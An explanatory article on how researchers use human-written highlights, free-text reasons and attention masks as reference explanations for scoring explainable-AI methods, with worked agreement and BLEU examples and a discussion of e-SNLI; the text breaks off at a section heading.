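# Human-written explanations as ground truth for evaluating AI explanations

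## The annotation task and what it is meant to supply

Explainable AI is research on making the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Many of its methods explain one output at a time. For example, after a model labels a film review as negative, a separate procedure might list the words that mattered most to that label or give a reason for it in a sentence. Some procedures score every word of a text, or every pixel of an image, for its importance to the output. Researchers call these scores a saliency map.

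These explanations need checking. In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) note that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output from the same model. Researchers can check an ordinary prediction against the "ground truth", the answer on record as correct. An explanation usually has no such record, because writing one would require knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation is meant to reveal. A common substitute is to ask people to explain the label for the same input, then score the machine explanation by how closely it matches theirs. Many papers call this human reference explanation a gold explanation.

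*A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI* (Chromik and Schuessler, 2020) describes an annotation task as one in which participants "provide a suitable explanation given input and output of a model". It sorts this and other tasks used in human studies of explanations by what participants receive and what they must provide in return.

| Task | The participant receives | The participant gives back |
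|---|---|---|
| Verification | input, output, explanation | a judgment of how satisfactory the explanation is |
| Forced choice | input, output, several competing explanations | a choice among the explanations |
| Forward simulation | input, explanation | a prediction of the output |
| Counterfactual simulation | input, output, explanation, a different output | the changes to the input that would produce the different output |
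| Annotation | input, output | an explanation |

Their list has two more entries, which describe a whole activity more than an exchange of information. In "Clever Hans" detection, participants try to spot a flawed model. In system usage, they do the job the system was built for, and researchers measure how good their decisions are. Chromik and Schuessler had tested the scheme on 34 publications but presented it as preliminary, warning that its categories overlap and leave gaps.

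Annotation differs from the rest of the table in that the participant never sees a machine explanation. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, call this the feed-forward setting, as opposed to feedback, where people review explanations that already exist. They note that feedback requires someone to produce an explanation first, that the verdict applies only to the explanations under review, and that seeing an explanation may bias the reviewer. Feed-forward annotation avoids these problems. Once people have marked up a set of texts, researchers can score any number of explanation methods against the marks, including methods invented later.

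However, annotation is less closely connected to the model than prediction is. A participant who correctly predicts an output from an explanation has learned something from it about how the model behaves. An annotator knows only the model's input and output, and uses ordinary human understanding of the task to explain how one led to the other.

### One film review from input to score

Take an invented review of ten words: "Painfully slow, clumsy dialogue ruins a film with good actors." A model reads it and outputs "negative".

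Annotator A receives the review and its label and is asked to mark the words that justify the label. A marks words 1 to 3, "Painfully slow, clumsy". A is also asked for a reason in their own words and writes, "Bad dialogue spoils the film, and the cast can't save it." The marked words and the written reason are the reference explanations.

A saliency method now explains the same output, scoring "film" 0.35, "ruins" 0.25 and "clumsy" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over the other seven words. A's marks are yes-or-no decisions, so the researcher makes the scores comparable by keeping only the top three words. Of these, only "clumsy" is among A's three words, so precision (the share of the machine's words that A marked) and recall (the share of A's words that the machine recovered) are both 1/3. F1, their harmonic mean, is therefore 0.33. The cut-off loses information, since "film" and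 "clumsy" now count equally. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* (Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of human explanations for text labels, recommends measures that can compare the raw scores with the human marks directly. If the machine explanation were a sentence, the researcher would compare it with A's sentence, often by a measure of shared wording such as BLEU.

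The two mismatched words behind the low score of 0.33 are mismatched for different reasons. "Ruins" is a good reason to call the review negative, but A had already marked enough to make the case and stopped. A human reader wouldn't count "film" as a reason, yet the model may really have used it, perhaps because the negative reviews in its training data tended to say "film" and the positive ones "movie". If so, the saliency map gets a lower score for correctly showing what the model used.

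*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model did to reach its output. An explanation can have either one without the other. Researchers usually treat overlap with human explanations as a measure of plausibility, but they disagree about what else it might be evidence of. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that most papers never name the quality they are measuring, and give Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark as an example.

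### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets with textual explanations, distinguishes three forms of explanation. Annotator A supplied two of them.

A highlight is an explanation made by marking words or passages of the input; many papers call it a rationale. Highlights are fairly quick to collect. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite several studies in which asking for them at most doubled the time an annotator needed for tasks such as judging the sentiment or topic of a text. They are also easy to score, because the person and the machine both select from the words of the input. But an annotator can only mark text that is present. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a dataset on personal attacks in online comments, where the reason for the label "no attack" is the absence of an attack, which an annotator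 cannot highlight.

In a free-text explanation, annotators give their reasons in their own sentences. They can draw on knowledge from outside the input and describe how parts of the input relate. When A writes that the cast can't save the film, A is weighing the actors against the dialogue, which no set of marked words could express. Free-text explanations are harder to score than marked words, because two annotators can give the same reason in sentences that share almost no words.

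Structured explanations lie in between. Annotators write in ordinary language but under constraints that the dataset's designers set. For the film review, a form might ask for a chain of facts: "The dialogue is slow. Slow dialogue counts against a film." Each explanation in WorldTree, a dataset of elementary-school science questions, is built this way from single-sentence facts, 6.3 on average, that share words with one another, the question and the answer. A fixed structure makes explanations easier to compare, but designers who impose one assume they know what form people's reasons take. Wiegreffe and Marasović advise first running a pilot study to see how people explain the task without constraints, and imposing a structure only if one appears in their explanations.

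### Which label the annotator explains

Chromik and Schuessler's definition refers to a model's output, and the film example followed it. Most datasets that researchers use as ground truth for explanations instead contain what Wiegreffe and Marasović describe as human justifications for the true label, meaning the answer that the dataset records as correct. Annotators can write these justifications without a model, and researchers later score explanations of many different models against the same justifications.

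The difference is easy to overlook when a model gives the correct answer. But suppose the model had called the review positive because of the words "good actors". An accurate saliency map would rank those two words highest. The reference explanation, which justifies "negative", would still be "Painfully slow, clumsy". The map would score zero because of the model's mistake, even though it accurately explained the prediction.

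One remedy is to score only the cases that the model gets right. The companion website to Dembinsky and colleagues' review cites a recommendation to keep only predictions that are both correct and sufficiently confident. This removes the clearest mismatches, but it still assumes, as the site states, that a model with the right answer reached it for the intended reason. The model that relied on "film" had the right answer but did not reach it that way. Restricting the test also leaves out the errors, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that people should be able to interpret wrong predictions just as well as correct ones.

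The label being explained may be given to the explainer by a model, a dataset or another person, or the explainer may choose it. Both arrangements are common, and a table of datasets at Utrecht University records the wording of many instructions. In a 2021 benchmark, Mohseni and colleagues told workers the sentiment of a film review and asked them to select the words that explain it. In 2020, Sen and colleagues had participants first decide whether a review was positive, negative or neither, and then highlight every word that indicated the sentiment they had chosen. Malik and colleagues asked legal experts to predict the outcome of Indian Supreme Court cases and to mark the sentences that explained the judgment.

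When annotators explain a label they were given, the researcher assumes that they believe it. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite evidence against this assumption from several language tasks. They write that an annotator who is unsure of the label produces an explanation that is "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". The finished dataset would not show which explanations are guesses and which are reasons the annotator holds. They recommend having the same person supply both label and explanation, or at least asking whether the annotator agrees with the label. One study of web-page relevance in the Utrecht table allowed for this doubt by requiring workers to describe why they agreed or disagreed with "Tom's decision". If annotators choose their own labels, they may choose different ones. Their explanations then justify different answers, and someone has to decide which will count as the reference.

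### Measuring how far two people agree

So far the film review has had one annotator. Annotator B, working separately from the same label, marks words 2 to 4, "slow, clumsy dialogue". With 1 for a marked word and 0 for an unmarked one, the two highlights look like this:

| | Painfully | slow | clumsy | dialogue | ruins | a | film | with | good | actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
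| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of words on which A and B made the same decision. They both marked 2 words and both left 6 unmarked, so they agree on 8 of the 10 words, or 0.80.

*Intersection over union*, also known as the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that both marked by the number that at least one marked. Both marked "slow" and "clumsy", and at least one marked each of the first four words, so the result is 2/4 = 0.50.

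*F1* scores one annotator's highlight against the other's, which serves as the reference. With A's highlight as the reference, two of B's three words are also in A's (precision 2/3), and B has found two of A's three (recall 2/3), so F1 is 0.67. Swapping A and B gives the same F1. If J is the intersection over union, F1 = 2J / (1 + J). For a single pair of highlights, the two measures therefore carry the same information, though F1 is higher whenever the overlap is partial.

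*Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement that the researcher observes and D_e is the disagreement to expect if chance had handed out the marks. A and B disagree on two words of ten, so D_o = 0.20. For D_e, put all 20 decisions in one pool: 6 are ones and 14 are zeros. Two decisions drawn at random from the pool differ with probability (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19) = 168/380, or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.442, which comes to about 0.55. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

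The four measures differ on the same two highlights mostly because of how they treat the six words that nobody marked. Raw agreement counts each of these words as a match, while intersection over union and F1 ignore them. Alpha includes them but corrects for matches expected by chance, which are common because most words are unmarked. The effect of unmarked words grows with the length of the text. If the review had a hundred words and A and B still marked only the same four between them, raw agreement would rise to 0.98 and alpha to about 0.66, close to F1. Intersection over union and F1 would not change.

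Krippendorff's worked example shows that raw agreement can be substantial even when agreement is barely better than chance. Two observers judge ten items and, like A and B, produce 6 ones and 14 zeros, but they disagree on four items instead of two. Their raw agreement is still 0.60, while alpha is only 0.095.

For this reason an agreement figure means little without the name of the measure. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) describes a collection of news articles in which two annotators looked for signs of forced labour. On the 100 articles that both of them read, their agreement was an F1 score of 0.81 for the labels and an intersection over union of 0.73 for the highlights. These figures don't show whether the annotators agreed more on the labels or on the highlights, because the two measures aren't directly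 comparable. For a single pair of highlights, an intersection over union of 0.73 equals an F1 of 0.84.

All four measures also compare only the positions of marks, not their meaning. A and B clearly meant to mark the same complaint but placed its boundaries one word apart. Some researchers use a more forgiving score that counts two passages as a match when they overlap by more than half. A and B overlap by exactly half, so they still wouldn't match.

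B, a second person explaining the same label of the same review, scored only 0.67 against A, so 0.67 is a fairer benchmark than 1 for the machine explanation's 0.33. Herrewijnen and colleagues report that agreement on highlights is often low even among people who agree on the label, although it is usually better than random marking. They expect machine explanations to match human highlights poorly too when people agree little with each other.

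### How common the practice is

Wiegreffe and Marasović counted 65 datasets with textual explanations in 2021, and people had annotated more than 90% of them. Most of the work was then only a year or two old. There is no direct update of that count. The review's website, ExNLP Datasets, is open to new entries but gives no running total, and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) still cites the 2021 review as the extensive one. Herrewijnen and colleagues, who covered literature up to 2023, list 43 dataset entries for single-text classification alone, which excludes question answering and other tasks that make up much of the 2021 list.

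Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. The largest group was comparison with a ground-truth dataset, with 119 publications; the next largest had 75. The DFKI website lists 69 of the 119 under human-annotated data. The other 50 used synthetic data, which researchers construct so that they know in advance which features determine the label. The figure of 69 somewhat overstates the use of annotation tasks, because some of those publications reused existing material, such as boxes that people had drawn around objects in images for another purpose. The review counted only new proposals, so it doesn't show how often researchers apply such measures in routine work.

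Software has made it easy to use existing human explanations routinely. *EvalxNLP* (2025) presents a toolkit for comparing explanation methods that includes three datasets of human highlights, covering film reviews, hateful posts and sentence pairs. But collecting new explanations from people is still slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models to write them instead. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* tests both human-written and model-written explanations, and uses the human ones only where a dataset includes them.

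## Human attention masks for images and text

When two annotators mark different words, a researcher can recruit more annotators and add up their marks. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) did this for photographs and documents in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, with ten annotators per item. They call the result a human-attention mask, although it records what people chose to mark and involved no eye tracking.

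The benchmark contains 100 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from the public collection PASCAL VOC, 50 for each of 20 classes such as cat, boat and sofa. It also contains 200 film reviews, half positive and half negative, and 200 newsgroup posts, half about medicine and half about electronics.

The annotators, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (a marketplace for small online jobs), explained a label they were given. In photographs, they drew loops with the mouse around the "salient area(s) that explain the target" object, and in texts they selected words and phrases. Each worker annotated 12 items. The first two were the same for everyone and served as an attention check.

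The 2018 pilot by Mohseni and Ragan had a stricter instruction. Participants circled the area that mattered most for identifying the object, or the part without which they could not have identified it. An annotator can check whether an area meets this standard by imagining it covered up. The later wording lets people decide what counts as explaining. The pilot also had physicians and electrical engineers mark the newsgroup posts, whereas crowd workers did this in 2021.

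### From ten sets of marks to one weighted mask

Each pixel or word gets a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of annotators who marked it. If A and B were the only annotators of the film review, "slow" and "clumsy" would have a weight of 1, "Painfully" and "dialogue" 0.5, and the other six words 0.

For photographs, two of the researchers then traced the exact outline of each target object, and the team deleted all marks outside it. This removes accidental marks, but it would also remove background that an annotator marked on purpose, such as the water under a boat. If a network recognizes boats partly by the water, its saliency map therefore loses points even if the map is accurate.

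The traced outline could serve as a reference by itself, and many researchers use such outlines. But an outline treats every part of the object as equally important. Suppose a cat consists of four parts of equal size, and all ten annotators mark the head, four the body, two the legs and none the tail. One saliency map highlights only the head and another only the tail:

| | Head | Body | Legs | Tail |
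|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted mask | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Saliency map 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saliency map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both maps are wrong about three of the four parts when compared with the outline, so their average error is 0.75. When compared with the weighted mask, the head map has an average error of 0.15 and the tail map has an average error of 0.65. The preference for heads is realistic, because Mohseni and colleagues found that people tended to select the faces of living things.

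Each weight is only the share of annotators who marked that part. The 0.4 for the body means that four out of ten marked it, and none were asked how much it mattered.

### Grad-CAM, LIME and a score without a cut-off

The 2021 experiments used saliency maps from two well-known methods.

Grad-CAM works on networks that process an image through layers of feature detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a coarse grid showing where in the image it responded. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much its detector contributed to the chosen class, adds the grids and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The resulting map is a smooth blob because the grids are coarse.

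LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple model to these records and uses each patch's weight in that model as its importance. LIME maps look blocky because each patch gets a single weight. In the 2018 pilot, LIME had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58 against the human masks, so most of what it highlighted lay outside the areas people had marked.

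Precision and recall require a cut-off that turns graded scores into yes or no. In 2021 the researchers avoided one by using the mean absolute error:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the saliency score of pixel i, hᵢ is its weight in the human mask, and n is the number of pixels. They reported 1 − MAE, so higher scores are better. If the average runs over the whole image, background that both maps leave blank counts as agreement, just as unmarked words do in raw agreement, so small objects would tend to get high scores.

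Using a cut-off instead of graded scores can change the result of a comparison. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, scored four saliency methods against four forms of reference: regions, boundaries, boxes and points. Applying a cut-off changed which form matched best for three of the four methods on a set of chest scans, and for one of the four on brain scans.

### Masks, outlines and people's ratings

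Mohseni and colleagues ran their experiments on only 100 of the photographs, all of cats or dogs, and on none of the texts. They made Grad-CAM maps for a standard image classifier, VGG-19, and scored each map against both the weighted mask and the outline. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, so maps that scored higher against one mostly scored higher against the other. A statistical test showed that the scores were not interchangeable, which the researchers took as a sign that the weighted mask contains additional information. This is weak evidence, because a mask with many low weights would give different scores from an all-or-nothing outline even if the weights were meaningless.

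Their comparison with human ratings is more informative. They asked 200 other people to rate "how good" the AI was at explaining the object, from 1 to 10. Ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores against the weighted mask and at 0.268 with scores against the outline. Scores against the weighted mask therefore track human ratings more closely, but they account for only about 18% of the variation in ratings (the squared correlation), compared with 7% for the outline.

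The researchers attribute part of the remaining gap to biases in the ratings:

- Raters gave LIME maps lower ratings than Grad-CAM maps, and the relation between rating and measured error differed between the two methods. The researchers suspect that LIME's blocky look put people off.
- Raters were more critical of maps that missed part of the object than of maps that spilled into the background.
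- Nobody rated any map below 3, although several scored under 0.3 against both references. These were photographs with more than one cat or dog, where the map pointed to only one.

Calling these patterns biases assumes that the mask is right and the raters are wrong. That's plausible for the blocky look but much less convincing for the photographs with several animals, since one cat is enough to justify the label "cat". In those photographs, the raters may have had the better idea of an explanation, and the mask may have covered more than an explanation needs.

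### The Dresden experiments

Neither overlap scores nor ratings show whether the marked areas contain enough information to identify the image. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* by blacking out 95% of each image and asking people and a neural network to classify what was left.

The study used 60 photographs of three types: objects (lighthouses and windmills), indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). The visible 5% of each photograph was chosen in four ways. One used the gaze of 25 people in an earlier study, tracked by a camera as they classified the full images, and another used the shapes those people drew around the most relevant area. The other two used saliency maps of a ResNet-152 network, made with Grad-CAM and with XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them by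 the importance of their pixels.

In the first experiment, 24 participants saw a class name, then a segment, and decided whether the two matched. Wrong names were too easy to reject, because people could rule out "desert" for a dark square without recognizing a computer monitor. In the second experiment, with 24 new participants, wrong names therefore came only from the same image type, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers then gave the same segments to the network and counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five of 365 classes.

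| Correct answers | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects: people | 96.0% | 95.8% | 85.0% | 92.5% |
| Objects: network | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Indoor scenes: people | 93.8% | 91.0% | 94.0% | 83.8% |
| Indoor scenes: network | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Landscapes: people | 87.1% | 89.6% | 85.0% | 80.6% |
| Landscapes: network | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

The rows for people come from the second experiment. People would score 50% by guessing and the network little more than 1%, so scores in the table can be compared within a row but not between people and the network.

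People and the network both did better on objects with XRAI than with Grad-CAM, which often showed the base of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the distinctive top. Both did better on landscapes with Grad-CAM, though the network got only three of 20 images right with it and none with XRAI. Indoor scenes allow no comparison at 5%. With larger segments, the network did best on indoor scenes using XRAI, whereas people had found XRAI the hardest at 5%. The researchers didn't test people on the larger segments, so the agreement between people and the network is well supported only for objects.

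People did about equally well with the human-made segments from gaze and from drawing, and 32 of them gave the two kinds average ratings of 7.9 and 7.8 on a scale of 1 to 10. The network succeeded more than twice as often with drawings of objects as with gaze. Müller and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the shape of the gaze segments caused this difference. Gaze and drawing covered much of the same content, but gaze produced scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people could ignore and the network perhaps could not.

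Drawings of objects also worked better for the network than the explanations of its own decisions did. So human marks can pick out evidence that a network can use. But this doesn't show that the network relied on those areas when it had the whole image, and a mostly black picture is an unusual input for it.

The method of collecting human masks therefore matters when researchers use them as a standard. A researcher who validated masks with people would find gaze and drawing equally good, while one who validated them with this network would discard gaze. A low overlap score between a human mask and a saliency map also doesn't show why they differ. Müller and colleagues list three possible causes: the network used unsuitable areas, the saliency method misidentified the areas the network used, or the people were wrong about which areas matter.

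People can misjudge which parts of an image matter. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators ranked pieces of a scene by relevance. The annotators put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. Other people then needed fewer pieces to recognize the scene when a machine, rather than the annotators, had ranked the pieces. The masks of Mohseni and colleagues would have the same weakness for scenes, because they remove everything outside the object.

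### Better networks, lower scores

Recent work makes the first of the three causes more likely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) used ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the parts of an image that matter for recognizing an object. The human maps were highly consistent across people. Up to a point, more accurate networks matched them better, and the best match captured about half of the variation in the human maps. Beyond that point, the match fell sharply as accuracy rose, because the networks increasingly used features such as background textures and watermarks. A faithful saliency map of a more accurate network can therefore score lower than a faithful map of a less accurate one.

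Maps of the same image can also differ between networks. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from networks trained on judgments of image authenticity. The maps agreed only moderately between network designs, and much less than within a single design, so one human mask can't closely match all of them.

A low score may also be close to the best achievable. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 images. The maps of two people doing the same task correlated at only about 0.25 to 0.27 on average. When the task was to describe the image, the closest model's map correlated with people's maps at 0.22, which is 89% of the correlation between two people. The task also changed where people looked. The average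 map for describing a scene correlated at 0.66 with the average map for saying what a person in the scene was paying attention to.

### Newer image references

Researchers still build weighted masks. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 100 people 52 AI-generated pictures and asked them to click on one or two spots that revealed the picture was AI-generated and to explain why. The researchers drew a circle around each click, added up the circles and compared the result with maps from 16 saliency methods. When they rebuilt the masks using only the clicks that came with one kind of reason, such as bad lighting or impossible physics, the best similarity fell from about 0.47 to between 0.18 and 0.43. They conclude that detectors don't isolate such concepts. But each of these masks rests on fewer clicks, which alone could lower the similarity.

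Other work has gone back to yes-or-no masks and largely replaced the annotators. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) assembled about 31,000 masks for 1,000 images, covering colours, textures and actions as well as objects. They reused about 18,000 from existing datasets. Software proposed the rest, and three AI models voted on which to keep. Human evaluators then reviewed a sample of 500 results, and 82.6% of their ratings were positive. Because they checked proposals instead of annotating the images themselves, their ratings don't show what they would have marked unprompted. The best of the tested models reached an average precision of 31.2% against these masks, compared with 5.8% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models fail to use the right visual evidence, though errors in the masks or in the method of extracting the models' evidence could explain part of the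 result.

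## e-SNLI: free-text explanations for half a million sentence pairs

Researchers can't add up ten written reasons the way they can add up ten people's marks on a photograph. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected more than half a million written reasons for the dataset *e-SNLI*, and their experiments cast doubt on the usual way of comparing machine explanations with human ones.

e-SNLI extends SNLI, an older dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). The three labels are roughly equally common. According to *NILE* (2020), which presents a later model for the same data, the premises are image captions, and crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each label.

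These workers left clues to the labels in their hypotheses. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and earlier researchers had trained a model that got 67% of the labels right without seeing the premise. Camburu and colleagues expected these clues to be much less useful for writing a correct explanation. They trained one network to label pairs and another to explain them, both from the hypothesis alone. On the same 100 test pairs, the first network got 66 labels right, but the second network's explanations earned 6.83 points out of 100 when the researchers graded them by hand.

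### From sentence pair to explanation

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk received a premise, a hypothesis and the label already assigned to the pair, and had to explain that label even if they would have chosen a different one. In one pair, the premise was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", the hypothesis was "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" and the label was "contradiction". The worker first highlighted the words that seemed essential for the label, then used them in an explanation: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

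The requirements depended on the label:

| Given label | Words to highlight | What the explanation has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one in the premise | every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise |
| Contradiction | at least one in each sentence | at least one conflict |
| Neutral | at least one in the hypothesis, none in the premise | at least one detail that the premise leaves open |

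Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the reason for the rule for neutral pairs. Workers tended to look for details in the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, when they should have done the reverse. For example, a premise in which two doctors operate on a patient leaves open whether the patient is a man, so the word to explain is "man", in the hypothesis. The rule directed workers to such words, but it also left the highlights for neutral pairs too incomplete to serve as explanations by themselves.

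The web page then checked each explanation automatically. It rejected any text that had fewer than three words or copied the premise or hypothesis. An explanation also had to repeat at least half of the highlighted words exactly, which kept it on topic. Requiring all of them might have forced workers to write ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also had to include words that weren't highlighted, because Camburu and colleagues thought a correct explanation needs to state a link between the highlighted words.

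Workers also had to write explanations that make sense without the sentence pair. For example, "Anyone can knit, not just women" was considered better than "It cannot be inferred they are women." Wiegreffe and Marasović warn against treating this requirement as a mark of good explanations in general. It was chosen for this dataset, and a reader who has both sentences may not need an explanation that stands alone.

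Each training pair received one explanation, and each validation and test pair received three, for about 610,000 in all. Camburu and colleagues report that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, but that would come to 5.4 million. The thesis gives the average as 86, which roughly fits. Wiegreffe and Marasović had cited the figure of 860 as a sign that too few people wrote too much of the dataset. The lower average weakens their example, but the concern remains. Both versions give a standard deviation of 403, so some workers must have written many hundreds of explanations, and their habits could have affected the data.

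### The audit of 1,000 explanations

To measure quality, Camburu took a random sample of 1,000 explanations and graded each by hand from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). An explanation that gave only some of the required arguments received partial credit. For example, in one entailment pair, the premise is that three young men in hoods are facing a camera, and the hypothesis is that three hooded people are posing for a picture. A full explanation needs three arguments, so one that gives only the argument that young men are people scores 0.33.

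The overall error rate was 9.62%, with rates of 7.26% for neutral pairs, 9.38% for contradictions and 19.55% for entailments. These three rates would average about 12% if the labels were equally common, so the overall figure can be right only if the sample had a far smaller share of entailment pairs than the dataset.

Entailment was harder partly because workers had to give every argument, but they had an incentive to be brief and often gave only one. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also repeats part of the premise almost word for word, and workers just restated it. Camburu concedes in the thesis that this is not an error "strictly speaking", since such pairs contain nothing that needs explaining, but counted it as one because a worker could still have phrased the restatement as an argument. The entailment error rate therefore depends partly on what the grader thinks an explanation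 should look like.

### Are template explanations bad data?

The audit also counted uninformative explanations as incorrect. Some workers had filled in a formula such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which satisfies the automatic checks and works for any neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues listed 56 such templates and searched the whole dataset for explanations within ten single-character changes of one. They had workers rewrite the 11% that matched. *NILE* also dropped every training example whose explanation contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis, which left about 532,000.

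The argument against templates is that a short program could fill them in without understanding either sentence. An explanation that could be given for any pair doesn't explain why this particular pair has its label. Models trained on such explanations may also learn the template instead of the reasoning. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention a study in which models trained on e-SNLI produced template-like explanations for a related task.

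However, the rewriting did not remove templates from the dataset. In a later paper, which Wiegreffe and Marasović quote, Camburu and colleagues found that the explanations still largely follow 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". This time they called the patterns a "natural consequence of the task". Wiegreffe and Marasović agree that a template is not bad in itself, and they advise adopting a structure when people's own explanations show one.

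The two views are easier to reconcile if one looks at what goes into the blanks. The 56 rejected templates take the whole premise and the whole hypothesis, so filling them in requires no choice. To fill in "X is another form of Y", the writer has to find the two words that matter, so a dataset full of such sentences can be repetitive and still give good reasons.

Repetitive wording is a problem when the human explanations serve as references. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time. A model could therefore learn the typical wording of a "neutral" explanation and produce explanations that share many words with the human ones, without finding the right reason.

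### A BLEU score by hand

BLEU, the measure that Camburu and colleagues first used, comes from machine translation. It counts how many word sequences in a new text, the candidate, also occur in a human reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the candidate's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. A repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, stops very short candidates from scoring well. If the candidate has c words and the reference has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when the candidate is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. Researchers often multiply the result by 100.

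Take the explanation about the stick as the reference and compare it with two invented candidates:

| Candidate | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone carrying an object does not have empty hands." | 2/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is empty-handed." | 10/10 | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The correct explanation shares only "not" and "hands" with the reference and scores 0. The incorrect one drops "not", which reverses its conclusion, and scores 0.82. Researchers usually add up the counts over a whole test set before calculating the score, so a single zero doesn't make the whole score zero. But the incorrect explanation still scores higher when each is compared with the reference individually.

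Models do make errors of this size. One model that Camburu and colleagues trained explained that firefighters "putting out of a subway station" need not be putting out a fire. The explanation would have been good if the first "putting" had been "coming", but the researchers gave it a score of 0.

### Models that scored as well as people

Every test pair has three human explanations, so Camburu and colleagues could measure how well a person scores by using two as references and the third as the candidate. They scored three models against the same two references. They also graded the models' explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, counting only pairs that the model had labelled correctly.

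The first model in the table chose a label and then wrote an explanation for it. The other two wrote the explanation first, and a separate network chose the label from it. One of those two had an attention mechanism, which let it give more weight to particular words in the two sentences while writing.

| Source of the explanation | BLEU | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Third human explanation | 22.51 | not graded separately |
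| Label first | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 24.14 | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The label-first model's explanations had almost the same BLEU score against the references as a person's, although only about a third of the model's explanations were correct. The audit suggests that around nine in ten human explanations are correct. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human grading instead.

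Training probably explains how a model can match the references better than a person and still be wrong. The models learned to predict the next word in hundreds of thousands of these explanations, so they tend to produce the most typical phrases. Those phrases are likely to share words with any given reference, especially when the references follow a few dozen patterns. A person words things in their own way and may choose a different reason. One or two words often determine whether an explanation is correct, and BLEU gives them no more weight than the rest.

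In the film review, a second annotator's score was the benchmark for the model. On e-SNLI, a model can match a second annotator's score even when most of its explanations are wrong.

BLEU did rank the three models in the same order as the manual grades. It may therefore carry some information about similar models trained on the same data, though three models are too few to show this. But it clearly failed to indicate how good any of the explanations were.

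In *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, Abzianidze (2023) attributes the problem to a difference between explaining and translating. Good translations of a text resemble each other because the source determines most of their content, but a sentence pair constrains its explanation much less. In e-SNLI's validation data, the longest explanation of a pair averages 18.3 words and word parts, twice as many as the shortest. Abzianidze concludes that e-SNLI is not a reliable benchmark and that researchers should use structured explanations, which they can compare step by step. The usual alternative is to check 50 to 100 random explanations by hand, which is slow, hard to replicate and not representative.

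### Comparing meaning instead of wording

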